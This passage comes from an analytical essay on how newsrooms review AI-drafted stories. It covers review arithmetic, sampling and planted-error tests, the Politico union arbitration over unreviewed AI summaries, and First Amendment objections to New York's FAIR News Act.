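
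If all 52 Quartz articles were simple rewrites, one person could compare them with their sources in about six and a half hours, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that Quartz's promise is false. But if that person also had to choose the sources, prompt the system, find pictures and correct mistakes, she would have less than two minutes per article for those tasks in the rest of the workday.

Some of the articles also need more than a comparison. One that Press Gazette tested reports on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so a reviewer could check it against the bank's own figures. Another rates the accuracy of 25 technology predictions from 30 years ago. It contains at least 50 claims, two for each prediction, and would take a reviewer at least 100 minutes to check at two minutes a claim.

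Reach's publishing time for breaking news seems to leave little time for review, even of a rewrite. Its AI tool, Guten, cut the time to publish such news from nine minutes to 90 seconds, according to James and Taffler's *Reach plc delivers impactful journalism with AI driven Guten powered by AWS*, a post that Reach staff wrote with the company's cloud supplier. If the 90 seconds include the review, a journalist has time to read about 357 words once, but not to open the source.

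### More stories, more errors

The expected number of faulty stories that readers see is:

published faults = stories × fault rate × (1 − detection rate)

If 10% of drafts are faulty and the editor catches 80% of those, 2% of the stories she reviews will be published with faults. At 20 stories a day, that is about 100 faulty stories in a year of 250 working days. At 52 a day, it is about 260. Each story is no more likely to be faulty, but about two and a half times as many people may find something false about themselves in print, and the outlet has that many more corrections to make.

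The detection rate would probably fall as well. If it dropped to 40% because the editor had nine minutes for each story instead of 24, she would let through about three faulty stories a day, or nearly 800 a year. To get back to 100 a year at a 40% detection rate, the outlet would need a system with a fault rate of about 1.3%.

A publisher could reply that the extra stories also give readers thousands of correct reports they would not otherwise have had. That is a fair argument for covering more council meetings, but a weaker one for a site that mostly rewrites news available elsewhere, because readers gain little from another version and the rewriting can add errors.

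Publishers can also use the time AI saves for reporting. Chris Quinn says that freeing reporters in Cleveland from writing has given each of them the equivalent of an extra workday a week, according to The Spokesman-Review. But an executive at the newspaper chain McClatchy, introducing an AI tool to staff in March 2026, said, "We need more stories and we need more inventory," according to meeting attendees cited in TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*.

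An outlet that wants more stories can hire more reviewers. At 22 stories each, Quartz would need three people for 52 articles. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has moved in this direction. Maher reports in *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’* that the number of its reporters who use AI to turn press releases into stories has risen from seven at the end of 2023 to 36. These reporters have to check the facts and quotations. But reviewers cost money, so publishers look for ways to have each one handle more stories. Some of these ways keep a person in control of every story. In others, people control only the system. They decide what it may write about, test it and can switch it off, but do not decide on each story.

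### Giving the risky stories more time

An editor with 480 minutes to review 52 drafts can give more time to the riskier ones instead of about nine minutes to each. She could spend 30 minutes on each of the 12 that could do the most harm, such as a report of a criminal charge or advice about medicines, and three minutes on each of the other 40. In three minutes she can read a short draft and check its two or three most important facts.

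She would still control every story, although she would control the 40 less closely. If she stops opening them, she no longer has any control over those drafts as individual stories.

The hard part is deciding which drafts are risky. In December 2025 the news site Business Insider began a month-long trial of AI-generated stories, including politics briefs, lottery jackpots and obituaries of chief executives, with human editors overseeing them. Its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap that more reporting would not necessarily "add a ton of value" to these stories (*After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*). That is a sensible way to decide where to send reporters but a poor measure of how much checking a story needs. An obituary may need no new interviews, but it can do great harm if its subject is still alive or has been confused with somebody else.

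Sorting by topic also misses risks inside routine stories. A report on a company's quarterly results may mention in its last paragraph that the finance director left during a fraud inquiry. An editor has to read the whole draft, not just the headline, to see that it belongs in the pile for closer review. If an AI system does the sorting, stories it wrongly rates as safe will get too little attention, so the outlet should regularly check some of the drafts rated safe.

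### Approving a template

In 2014 the Associated Press, an American news agency, began using software from the company Automated Insights to write stories about company earnings. The software took figures from a financial data provider and fitted them into sentences by fixed rules. If profits per share were above analysts' forecasts, for example, it chose a sentence saying so. Staff checked the stories at first, but within months the agency was publishing most of them automatically. Its output rose to about 3,000 earnings stories a quarter, from about 300 when reporters wrote them.

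A person can check a template thoroughly because it can produce only a limited range of sentences. An editor can read every version, test it with unusual figures such as a loss or a missing forecast, and correct the wording once for all future stories. In that sense, she controls the language of each story before the software generates it. *The Washington Post* used similar software, Heliograf, to produce thousands of short stories from structured data such as election and Olympic results, according to Boing Boing's *Forbes is developing AI that writes first drafts of articles* (2019).

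But nobody had examined the facts of a particular story. In July 2015 an automated AP story said that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year. Netflix had just split each share into seven. The price of one share had dropped, but an investor's holding had more than doubled in value. The wording and arithmetic were correct, so a check of the template alone would have caught the error only if somebody had thought of share splits. An editor who knew the company would probably have found the claim absurd.

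Bloomberg automated headlines and had staff check them after publication. Lichtenberg, who used to work there, told the Reuters Institute that staff on the headline desk could find the profit per share in a company's press release in about five seconds. Software then cut this to a millisecond, and the staff began to "back-read the robot" and look for more information. Traders value the speed because they need the number at once, but some may act on a wrong headline before the person checking it can correct it.

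Generative AI weakens the case for template approval. An editor who approves a prompt has seen the instructions but not the sentences, which may differ each time. Testing 100 outputs gives her a good idea of what the system usually writes, but it can't show her all the possible wording, as reading a template would. A newsroom that wants to publish results or scores without an editor reading each story is therefore better off with rule-based templates than with a language model, because an editor will have approved all the wording, even though the stories will be duller.

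### Letting software check first

A second system can save an editor time by pointing her to likely mistakes. Guten warns the journalist if a quotation in the draft differs from the source, and it highlights names, places and dates that do not match, according to James and Taffler. Computers are good at such comparisons, so an editor with these warnings might spend only a few seconds on a quotation she would otherwise have looked up.

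They would not have helped with the grant in Norwick, where the names and figures matched the staff report and only the verb was wrong.

How much checking software helps depends on how the editor responds to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software catches 60% of faulty drafts and the editor used to catch half on her own. If she still catches half of what the software misses, together they catch 80%. If she relaxes and catches only a fifth of what it misses, they catch 68%, which is still more than she caught alone. In practice both may miss the same subtle faults, but the example shows that the software can be worth having even if it makes the editor somewhat less careful.

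The editor keeps control of each story only if she still reads every draft, just as journalists at VG check the suggestions that the newspaper's second model lets through. If she opens only the drafts the software flags, the detection rate in the example above is at most 60%, and nobody has made a decision about most of the stories.

### Checking a sample

Sampling review saves the most time, but editors can easily trust a good result too much. Suppose an editor picks 30 drafts at random from several thousand, checks them fully and finds no faults. Nearly 10% of all the drafts could still be faulty. If 9.5% were, she would have a 5% chance of picking 30 faultless drafts (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05), so the upper limit on the fault rate is about 9.5% at 95% confidence.

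Dividing three by the number of clean drafts gives a rough upper limit on the fault rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, the editor needs 299 clean drafts, which would take her more than 13 working days to review at nearly 22 minutes each.

The result also depends on how well the editor checks. If she catches only half of the faulty drafts, 30 drafts in which she finds no fault are compatible with a fault rate of about 19%. The result stops being reliable when the outlet changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model, because she tested a different system. A system that is nearly perfect on sport and poor on court cases may look fine if most of the sample is sport, so the editor should sample the riskier subjects separately.

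An outlet can hold back a batch of stories until an editor has checked a sample. Suppose ten of an outlet's 200 daily drafts are faulty, and its editor reads 20 at random and stops the batch if she finds a fault. Even if she notices every fault in the drafts she reads, there is about a one in three chance that all 20 are good and she releases all ten faulty ones. Her decision about the batch may often be right, but she has made no individual decision about the 180 stories she did not read.

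Sampling works best as a check on reviewers and AI systems together. For instance, an editor could review every draft while a colleague fully rechecks 30 approved stories a month.

### The case for controlling the system

*The Guardian*'s Storylines feature is one of the more careful examples of control over a system. It groups recent articles on a subject, such as Donald Trump, into three storylines, and the only text AI writes is a subtitle for each. The system receives only the headlines of the latest 200 articles, so it cannot pick up a stray detail from deep in one of them. Over two weeks, twenty senior editors each judged at least ten of its results, and the newspaper's data scientists used their comments to improve it. Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, said in Digiday's *Why The Guardian’s first reader-facing AI product isn’t a chatbot* that it started with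 ten subject pages, plans to avoid some subjects and has a "very large red button" to turn the feature off.

Those editors made at least 200 judgements between them, but the newspaper changed the system in response, so the judgements are better evidence about the earlier version than about the one readers see. The other precautions matter more. A wrong subtitle could mislead readers, but it is only a few words long and sits beside articles that journalists wrote and edited.

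*The New York Times* went further in August 2026, when it began testing AI summaries in its search function with a small group of users. According to a Semafor report cited in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), this was the first time the newsroom had tested AI-generated text that no journalist or editor checked before publication. Jim Luttrell, the union's leader at the newspaper, objected that AI summaries had led to embarrassing mistakes wherever they had been used, and he wants stronger safeguards in the staff's contract. Readers expect an answer to a search within seconds, so an editor cannot approve each summary in advance. The newspaper must either control the system as a whole or not offer the feature.

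The best argument for this kind of control is that it may leave fewer errors in print than a rushed review of every story. Suppose an outlet produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are faulty, and hurried editors catch 30% of those. Readers then see 35 faulty stories. If the editors instead used their time to find out why the system makes mistakes, and cut the fault rate from 5% to 2%, readers would see 20 faulty stories even if nobody read the drafts before publication. The improvement would also last, whereas editors who correct drafts one by one have to keep catching the same mistakes.

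That argument is strong for weather reports, sports results and other short texts whose errors are mostly harmless and easy to correct. It is much weaker for a story that accuses a named person of a crime, because a low average error rate does not help someone who is wrongly accused, and an editor who called the court could have prevented the harm. The outlet could improve the system and spend the remaining review time on such stories.

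The outlet also has to describe the arrangement accurately. Reuters' executive editor, Nick Tattersall, said at the event Press Gazette covered that Reuters tells readers about the AI in the "very limited" cases where AI creates content that would not otherwise exist, such as near-instant translations of earnings stories. He said it does not do so when AI tools help a journalist, who makes the final decision and is responsible for the story. An outlet that controls only its system could similarly tell readers that editors test the system and check a sample of its stories, and give the latest fault rate. It should not tell them that an editor reviews every story.

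## How a review can be proved and who may demand proof

When an outlet promises that an editor reviews every story, readers have to take its word for it. Ines's newspaper and Paul's would publish the same correct story about the Norwick pool, although only Ines checked it. To tell the two apart, somebody needs evidence from inside the newsroom and the right to ask for it. Unions sometimes have that right under their contracts, and journalists at Politico used it in 2025.

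### The Politico ruling

Politico, an American political news outlet, agreed its first contract in 2024 with the PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its sister title E&E News. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

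The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries used AI to cover the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate at the top of Politico's homepage. Report Builder, which Politico launched with the company Capitol AI in March 2025, let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words from the outlet's archive. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*, published before the hearing, gave the union's account of the errors. According to the union, one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. The union also said that Report Builder's output described *Roe v. Wade* as still law and included invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist.

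The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, and the case went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling both sides agree to accept. At the hearing in July 2025, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, defended Report Builder as a product "outside the newsroom". Citing Nieman Lab, Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* that Schatz thought the newsroom's standards should not apply because engineers had built the tool and editorial staff did not review its output. Asked whether he would publish some of its faulty output as articles, Schatz said no, because it did not reflect reality. He also called a report "not an article", according to MediaPost.

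Schatz's argument has some basis, since a subscriber who orders a report from a database may expect something rougher than a news story. But Politico sold the reports under its own brand, and they cited its journalists' work, so a subscriber had good reason to assume that the newsroom vouched for them. Under Schatz's argument, any publisher could also escape a promise of oversight by giving the work to its engineers.

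The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had breached both its duty to give notice and its duty of human oversight, according to the Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union. The union says he found that Politico had posted the live summaries without human editing and outside its normal publishing system, and that nobody had reviewed the reports. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of Report Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd". He accepted that AI is faster, but held that, as Politico had used it, it could not yet match human accuracy and reliability.

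Politico had also argued that the live summaries were not "newsgathering", a term the oversight clause depends on. Mammoth Times' *Landmark AI Arbitration Victory* (2025) quotes the arbitrator as replying that it was "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarise and publish it. The AI company TokenRing supplied that article, which reads like marketing, so this quotation is less reliable than the others. The reasoning is still plausible, because a reporter who watches a speech and writes down what is said is gathering news.

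Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, and that Politico must adapt quickly and did not plan to be left behind (statement reproduced in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the company agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

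The ruling supports the conclusion that a publisher that has promised human oversight breaks its promise if nobody examines the output at all. Correcting mistakes after publication may not be enough either. The union says Politico quietly removed errors from the live summaries. If so, somebody noticed the errors after publication, and the arbitrator still found a breach.

The arbitrator did not have to decide how much review is enough. Had an editor read each live summary for ten seconds and approved it unedited, Politico could have argued that this was oversight, and the union would have had no obvious answer in the contract's wording. Politico then closed both products, so nobody had to design a review that would satisfy the clause. The award binds only Politico and the PEN Guild. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but they will be interpreting different contracts.

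Proof was easy to get in this case because Politico's own witness said that editorial staff did not review the reports. A union would find it much harder to prove its case against a company that claimed an editor had approved every report.

### What other contracts require

The technology publisher Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and PCMag, reached a deal with its NewsGuild unit in July 2024. According to Nieman Lab, the deal requires anything generative AI creates to have "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities" and to be produced at their direction. This improves on Politico's clause because it covers all AI-generated content, so a company cannot argue about what counts as newsgathering, and because it specifies what kind of employee does the review. The clause still doesn't define "editorial review", and the contract doesn't restrict what the company may use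 AI to write.

Managers have since resisted even general wording. At *The New York Times*, the union proposed a contract clause requiring human oversight of any use of AI. In April 2026 management struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including this one, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The newspaper's principles already require human guidance and review when the newsroom uses generative AI. Managers said they did not want the same rule in a contract because the technology is changing and they need flexibility.

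Four months later the newspaper began testing AI search summaries that no editor checks before publication. Managers can fairly say that a strict clause might have blocked a useful experiment. The union can reply that readers get little assurance from a policy that management may relax whenever it has a new product.

ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative outlet, took a similar position. Its chief product officer, Tyson Evans, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was too soon to make explicit guarantees in a multiyear contract. Union members there held a one-day strike in April, partly over AI. A contract could address Evans's concern with a clause that expires after a year or lets either side reopen the AI terms when a new kind of tool appears.

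The Writers Guild of America East, which represents many broadcast and online journalists, has also bargained over AI. In March 2026, its units at ABC News, CBS News and Vox Media wrote to New York lawmakers that their latest contracts contained safeguards against generative AI. Their letters, collected in the guild's *Memorandum in Support*, don't describe the safeguards, so lawmakers couldn't tell from them whether any of these contracts requires a person to review a machine draft.

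A contract can change whose name appears on AI-rewritten journalism, as it has at McClatchy's newspapers. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has no union, versions of articles rewritten by the company's AI tool carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. At *The Sacramento Bee*, whose staff ratified a contract with AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names from these versions. A rewritten story instead carries the name of the editor who edited it, and a summary is credited only to the newspaper's staff.

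The table shows who could verify each of these terms or practices.

| Term or practice | Outlet | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice of a new AI tool | Politico | The union, from the launch date |
| Human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Politico | The union, with testimony or internal records |
| Review by people with editing responsibilities | Ziff Davis | The union, with testimony or internal records |
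| No reporter's byline without consent | *The Sacramento Bee* | The reporter |
| Editor's name on a rewritten story | *The Sacramento Bee* | Any reader, but only for the name |

A reader of *The Sacramento Bee* can see who is supposed to have edited a story, but not whether that editor compared it with the original. Enforcing the contract terms on the review itself therefore depends on internal evidence. American labour law generally requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to pursue a grievance, but the union can only obtain records that exist. A contract would be easier to enforce if it required a named editor to approve each machine draft in the publishing system and let the union inspect the record of approvals every few months.

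### Records of a review

The simplest record of a review contains the approver's name, the time of approval and the exact text approved. It shows who made the decision and whether anyone changed the story afterwards. Politico posted its live summaries outside its normal publishing system, so even this record may not have existed for those summaries.

A reviewer's name is easy to fake. Colleagues can share a login, a script can submit the approval, and software can attach the name of someone who never saw the story, as BNN's did. A newsroom can guard against this by sending each reviewer a daily list of the published stories approved under her name, so that she can object to any she doesn't recognise. The record intrudes little on her privacy if it stays inside the newsroom, but publishing her name can expose her to abuse.

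*Time on the page* can disprove a review more easily than it can prove one. An adult needs about 100 seconds to read the 400-word Norwick draft. If the log shows that Paul approved it eight seconds after opening it, he did not read it in that time. If it shows 30 minutes, he may have been away from his screen. Ines may have had the draft open for only five minutes because she spent the rest of the time reading the agenda and talking to the council clerk.

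To tell whether Paul was reading or at lunch, an outlet would have to record scrolling, mouse movements or keystrokes, but he could buy a cheap device that moves the mouse. This is the most intrusive of the records. It can also make reviews worse, because a manager who has a log of every editor's minutes will be tempted to ask why Ines takes three times as long as her colleagues. A less harmful version would store no individual times and only flag approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the text.

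An *edit history* preserves each version of a story and shows who changed what. It is useful evidence of review when an editor corrects a fact, but not when she rightly leaves a draft alone, and an editor can pad it with token edits. It is most useful after publication, when it would show, for example, whether an outlet had deleted a false sentence without telling readers, as the PEN Guild accused Politico of doing.

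Keeping old versions can also put sources and the outlet at risk. An early draft may contain a confidential source's name that the reporter later removed. In a defamation case, a comment such as "are we sure about this?" could help a claimant prove that the editor had doubts. The Supreme Court ruled in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that the First Amendment does not stop a claimant who must prove actual malice from asking journalists about their editorial decisions. Some lawyers will therefore advise an outlet to keep as little as possible, which protects it against claimants but leaves it unable to show that it was careful.

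*Source-check notes* come closest to recording the review itself. Ines might write beside the claim that a state grant will pay $400,000 that she rang the state's grants office at 2.10 p.m. and an official confirmed the approval. Another person can check the note by ringing the same office, which isn't possible with a login or a time log.

A language model could write ten such notes in a few seconds, so somebody has to test them. Suppose a colleague picks ten of Paul's notes at random and repeats the checks. If Paul invented a fifth of his notes, there is about an 89% chance that the ten include at least one invented note (1 − 0.8^10). Few editors would take that risk every month. Repeating a check can be inconclusive, because an official may have forgotten the call, but it works well when the note refers to a page in a document.

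If each note takes 20 seconds to write, ten notes add more than three minutes to a review that lasted about 22, so an editor who could check 22 stories in a day can check only 19. She could save much of this time by writing notes only for claims that could harm someone or that the story depends on.

The reviewer's notes also create the greatest risk to sources, because a full note records who confirmed what. For a confidential source, she can write "source A, known to the desk editor" and keep the name elsewhere. New York's shield law gives journalists strong protection against having to identify a confidential source, but it can't help if somebody steals or leaks the file.

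The *rejection rate* is the share of drafts that a reviewer rejects or, in a fuller count, rejects, holds or corrects. Like a run of unedited approvals, a low rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. An outlet can partly distinguish between these explanations by assigning drafts to its editors at random. If two editors, Ines and Paul, each receive 500 drafts from the same feed, they should receive about the same number of faulty ones. If she intervenes in 40 and he intervenes in four, he is probably missing faults, or she is intervening in drafts that were already correct. A third editor can check the 40 drafts to find out which.

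The comparison stops working if the outlet rewards a high rate, because both editors will start rejecting good drafts. If used sparingly, the comparison takes little work, requires no logging of anyone's screen, and exposes no sources. An outlet could also publish the combined figure for all its reviewers. However, a high figure does not prove careful editing, since it may only mean that the system produces bad drafts.

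### Planted errors

In a *planted-error test*, someone inserts known faults into drafts and sees whether the reviewer finds them. The share she finds estimates her detection rate. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. No newsroom appears to have published results from such a test.

Suppose an outlet gives Ines 5,000 drafts a year and plants a fault in one of every 50. That makes 100 tests, which would take her about four and a half working days. If she finds 80 of the faults, her detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If she found 16 faults in only 20 tests, the estimate would still be 80%, but the plausible range would be 58% to 92%, which covers both a mediocre reviewer and an excellent one.

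Results for a single kind of fault are even less certain. If five of the 20 planted faults are invented quotations and she finds all five, her detection rate for invented quotations could still be as low as 55%. An outlet that runs few tests should therefore combine results for a whole desk, which also makes the results harder to use against one person.

The tests can also help estimate how many faults reach readers. If Ines corrects real faults in 4% of ordinary drafts and finds 80% of the planted ones, about 5% of the system's drafts have faults (4% ÷ 0.8). She misses a fifth of those, so about 1% of all drafts reach readers with a fault. Software engineers have used the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

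This calculation depends on the planted faults being as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, and Ines finds only 40% of real faults, then 10% of drafts contain a fault and 6% run with one, six times the estimate. A manager who wants a better result can plant obvious mistakes. The outlet would do better to reuse faults it has published, such as reporting that a council had received a grant when it had only applied for one, and to let somebody outside the desk choose them.

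Reviewers can distort the result too. Someone who flags every draft will find every planted fault, so the outlet should include clean drafts in the tests and count the false alarms. Editors may warn each other when a test is under way. People also search harder when faults are common, so if an outlet plants them in every fifth draft, its reviewers will be more alert during the test than on a normal day.

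The practical dangers are manageable. A planted fault might be published, so the software must block a test draft even if the reviewer approves it. It is also a bad idea to plant faults that only a phone call could expose, because Ines might ring the council clerk about a claim the newspaper had made up. Nobody should plant a criminal accusation against a real person, in case the text leaks.

Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. It is reasonable to tell them that tests take place but not when, to show them each result immediately, and to agree with the union that managers won't discipline anyone for a few misses. The tests have a large advantage over the logs because they need no record of an editor's screen time or confidential sources. But they measure how she usually performs, so they can't prove that she checked last Tuesday's story about the pool. She would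 still need her notes for that.

### Whether the state should enforce it

The unions wanted a law because contracts protect relatively few journalists. About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review, and another 41% said they would join one if they could. The Freelancers Union told lawmakers that the vast majority of freelancers had no protection of this kind. Without a contract, a newsroom's policy is only a voluntary commitment, and Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild complains that managers can change it at will. In the dispute at *The New York Times*, managers declined to make their existing rule binding, which supports his complaint.

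When the New York legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, Rebecca Damon of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA called it a "meaningful, enforceable protection" in TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (2026). By then the bill required labelling but not review, so its opponents have mostly argued about labels. Only some of their objections would apply to a law that required review.

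Most of the constitutional debate goes back to *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for Florida's legislature when the *Herald* published editorials against him. A state law entitled him to a free reply of equal prominence, but the newspaper refused to print one. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the space and expense of printing replies could lead editors to avoid controversy. He added that even if replies cost nothing extra, the law intruded on the work of editors, whose choice of material is "the exercise of editorial control and judgment".

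One objection to mandatory labels is that they are **compelled speech**. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that the bill would make a news outlet carry the government's preferred message. He argues that requiring a notice about one technology but not others forces the outlet to take a position in a public controversy. Calvert (2026) also treats mandatory disclosure as a serious First Amendment question in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*.

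Purnell (2026), in *New York's FAIR News Act Would Set the Already Struggling Journalism Industry Back*, makes a similar argument for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Besides *Tornillo*, he cites *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. Courts let states require some "purely factual and uncontroversial" notices in advertising, under *Zauderer* (1985), but Purnell doubts that a vague notice about AI would qualify. A supporter could answer that "AI wrote this article" is purely factual, but it is uncertain whether a rule made for advertising would cover a news story.

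A duty to review would require no notice, so *Wooley* and *Zauderer* would matter much less.

The objection that the state is interfering with editing is stronger against a review duty than against a label. New York would have told newspapers how to decide whether to publish, and barred them from running a lawful text until they had followed its procedure. Burger's second point in *Tornillo* seems to apply directly.

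The state could reasonably reply that Florida dictated what the *Herald* had to print, while an editor with a duty to review could still print whatever she liked. The press also has to obey general laws, such as those on wages and union rights. In *Associated Press v. NLRB* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld an order that the AP reinstate an editor it had dismissed for union activity. But section 1154 applied only to news organisations, and since 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, the Court has been suspicious of laws that single out the press. No court has ruled on a duty to review AI-generated news, and the state could easily lose.

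Opponents of both worry about **political enforcement**. According to Ethics and Journalism, the free-speech group FIRE says the bill invites courts and the Attorney General to police how newsrooms use new technology, and could discourage critical coverage of those officials. The Post-Journal (2026) reports that senators also raised the danger of politically motivated cases during the floor debate.

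An Attorney General enforcing the label has to find out how much of a story a machine wrote. Under a review duty, the office would have to ask which documents the editor opened, whom she called and why she was satisfied. The answers would be in her source-check notes, which a newspaper has most reason to protect. A libel claimant can ask similar questions, but only about a statement that allegedly harmed the claimant, whereas an official could demand the records of a story with no errors in it.

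**Court orders** raise the same difficulty. Rottman fears that a judge could use the bill's injunction power to stop an outlet from publishing an unlabelled story. The judge could instead let the story stay online and order the outlet to label it. But to enforce a review duty, a judge would naturally order the outlet to withhold the story until somebody had reviewed it, and American courts very rarely allow the state to block publication in advance.

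Cost is the objection that best applies to a review duty. Printing a label costs almost nothing, while checking ten claims takes an editor about 20 minutes. In March 2026, when the bill still required review, Purnell warned that compliance could consume money that small newsrooms should spend on journalism. He noted that more than 3,500 American newspapers have closed since 2005. A local paper might use AI to summarise council meetings because it cannot afford to send a reporter. If it also cannot afford to check the summaries, a review duty would leave its readers with no coverage of those meetings.

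That is a real loss, though an unchecked account of a meeting that no journalist attended may be worth little. By contrast, a newspaper that already promises its readers human review would have to pay for keeping records, but it has told them that it already pays for the review itself.

Purnell thinks the market handles the problem better, because outlets depend on their readers' trust. Readers can punish an outlet for errors they discover, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* suffered for its list of imaginary books. But readers can't see the review itself, so they can't reward a careful one, or punish a missing one until something goes wrong.

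Contracts avoid the constitutional problem because the First Amendment restrains the government, not agreements between publishers and their staff. Union negotiations over the past two years have produced the strongest AI safeguards in newsrooms, according to Ethics and Journalism. Rottman supports efforts to keep the state from interfering with such bargaining. For outlets without a union, a state might use its ordinary law against deceptive business practices when a publisher falsely advertises that an editor checks every story. The publisher could still skip the review as long as it did not advertise it.

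In such a case, a court would have to decide whether a statement about editorial standards is advertising or protected speech, and the state would still need evidence from inside the newsroom. An outlet that feared a lawsuit could delete the promise from its website and keep publishing machine drafts that nobody has read.
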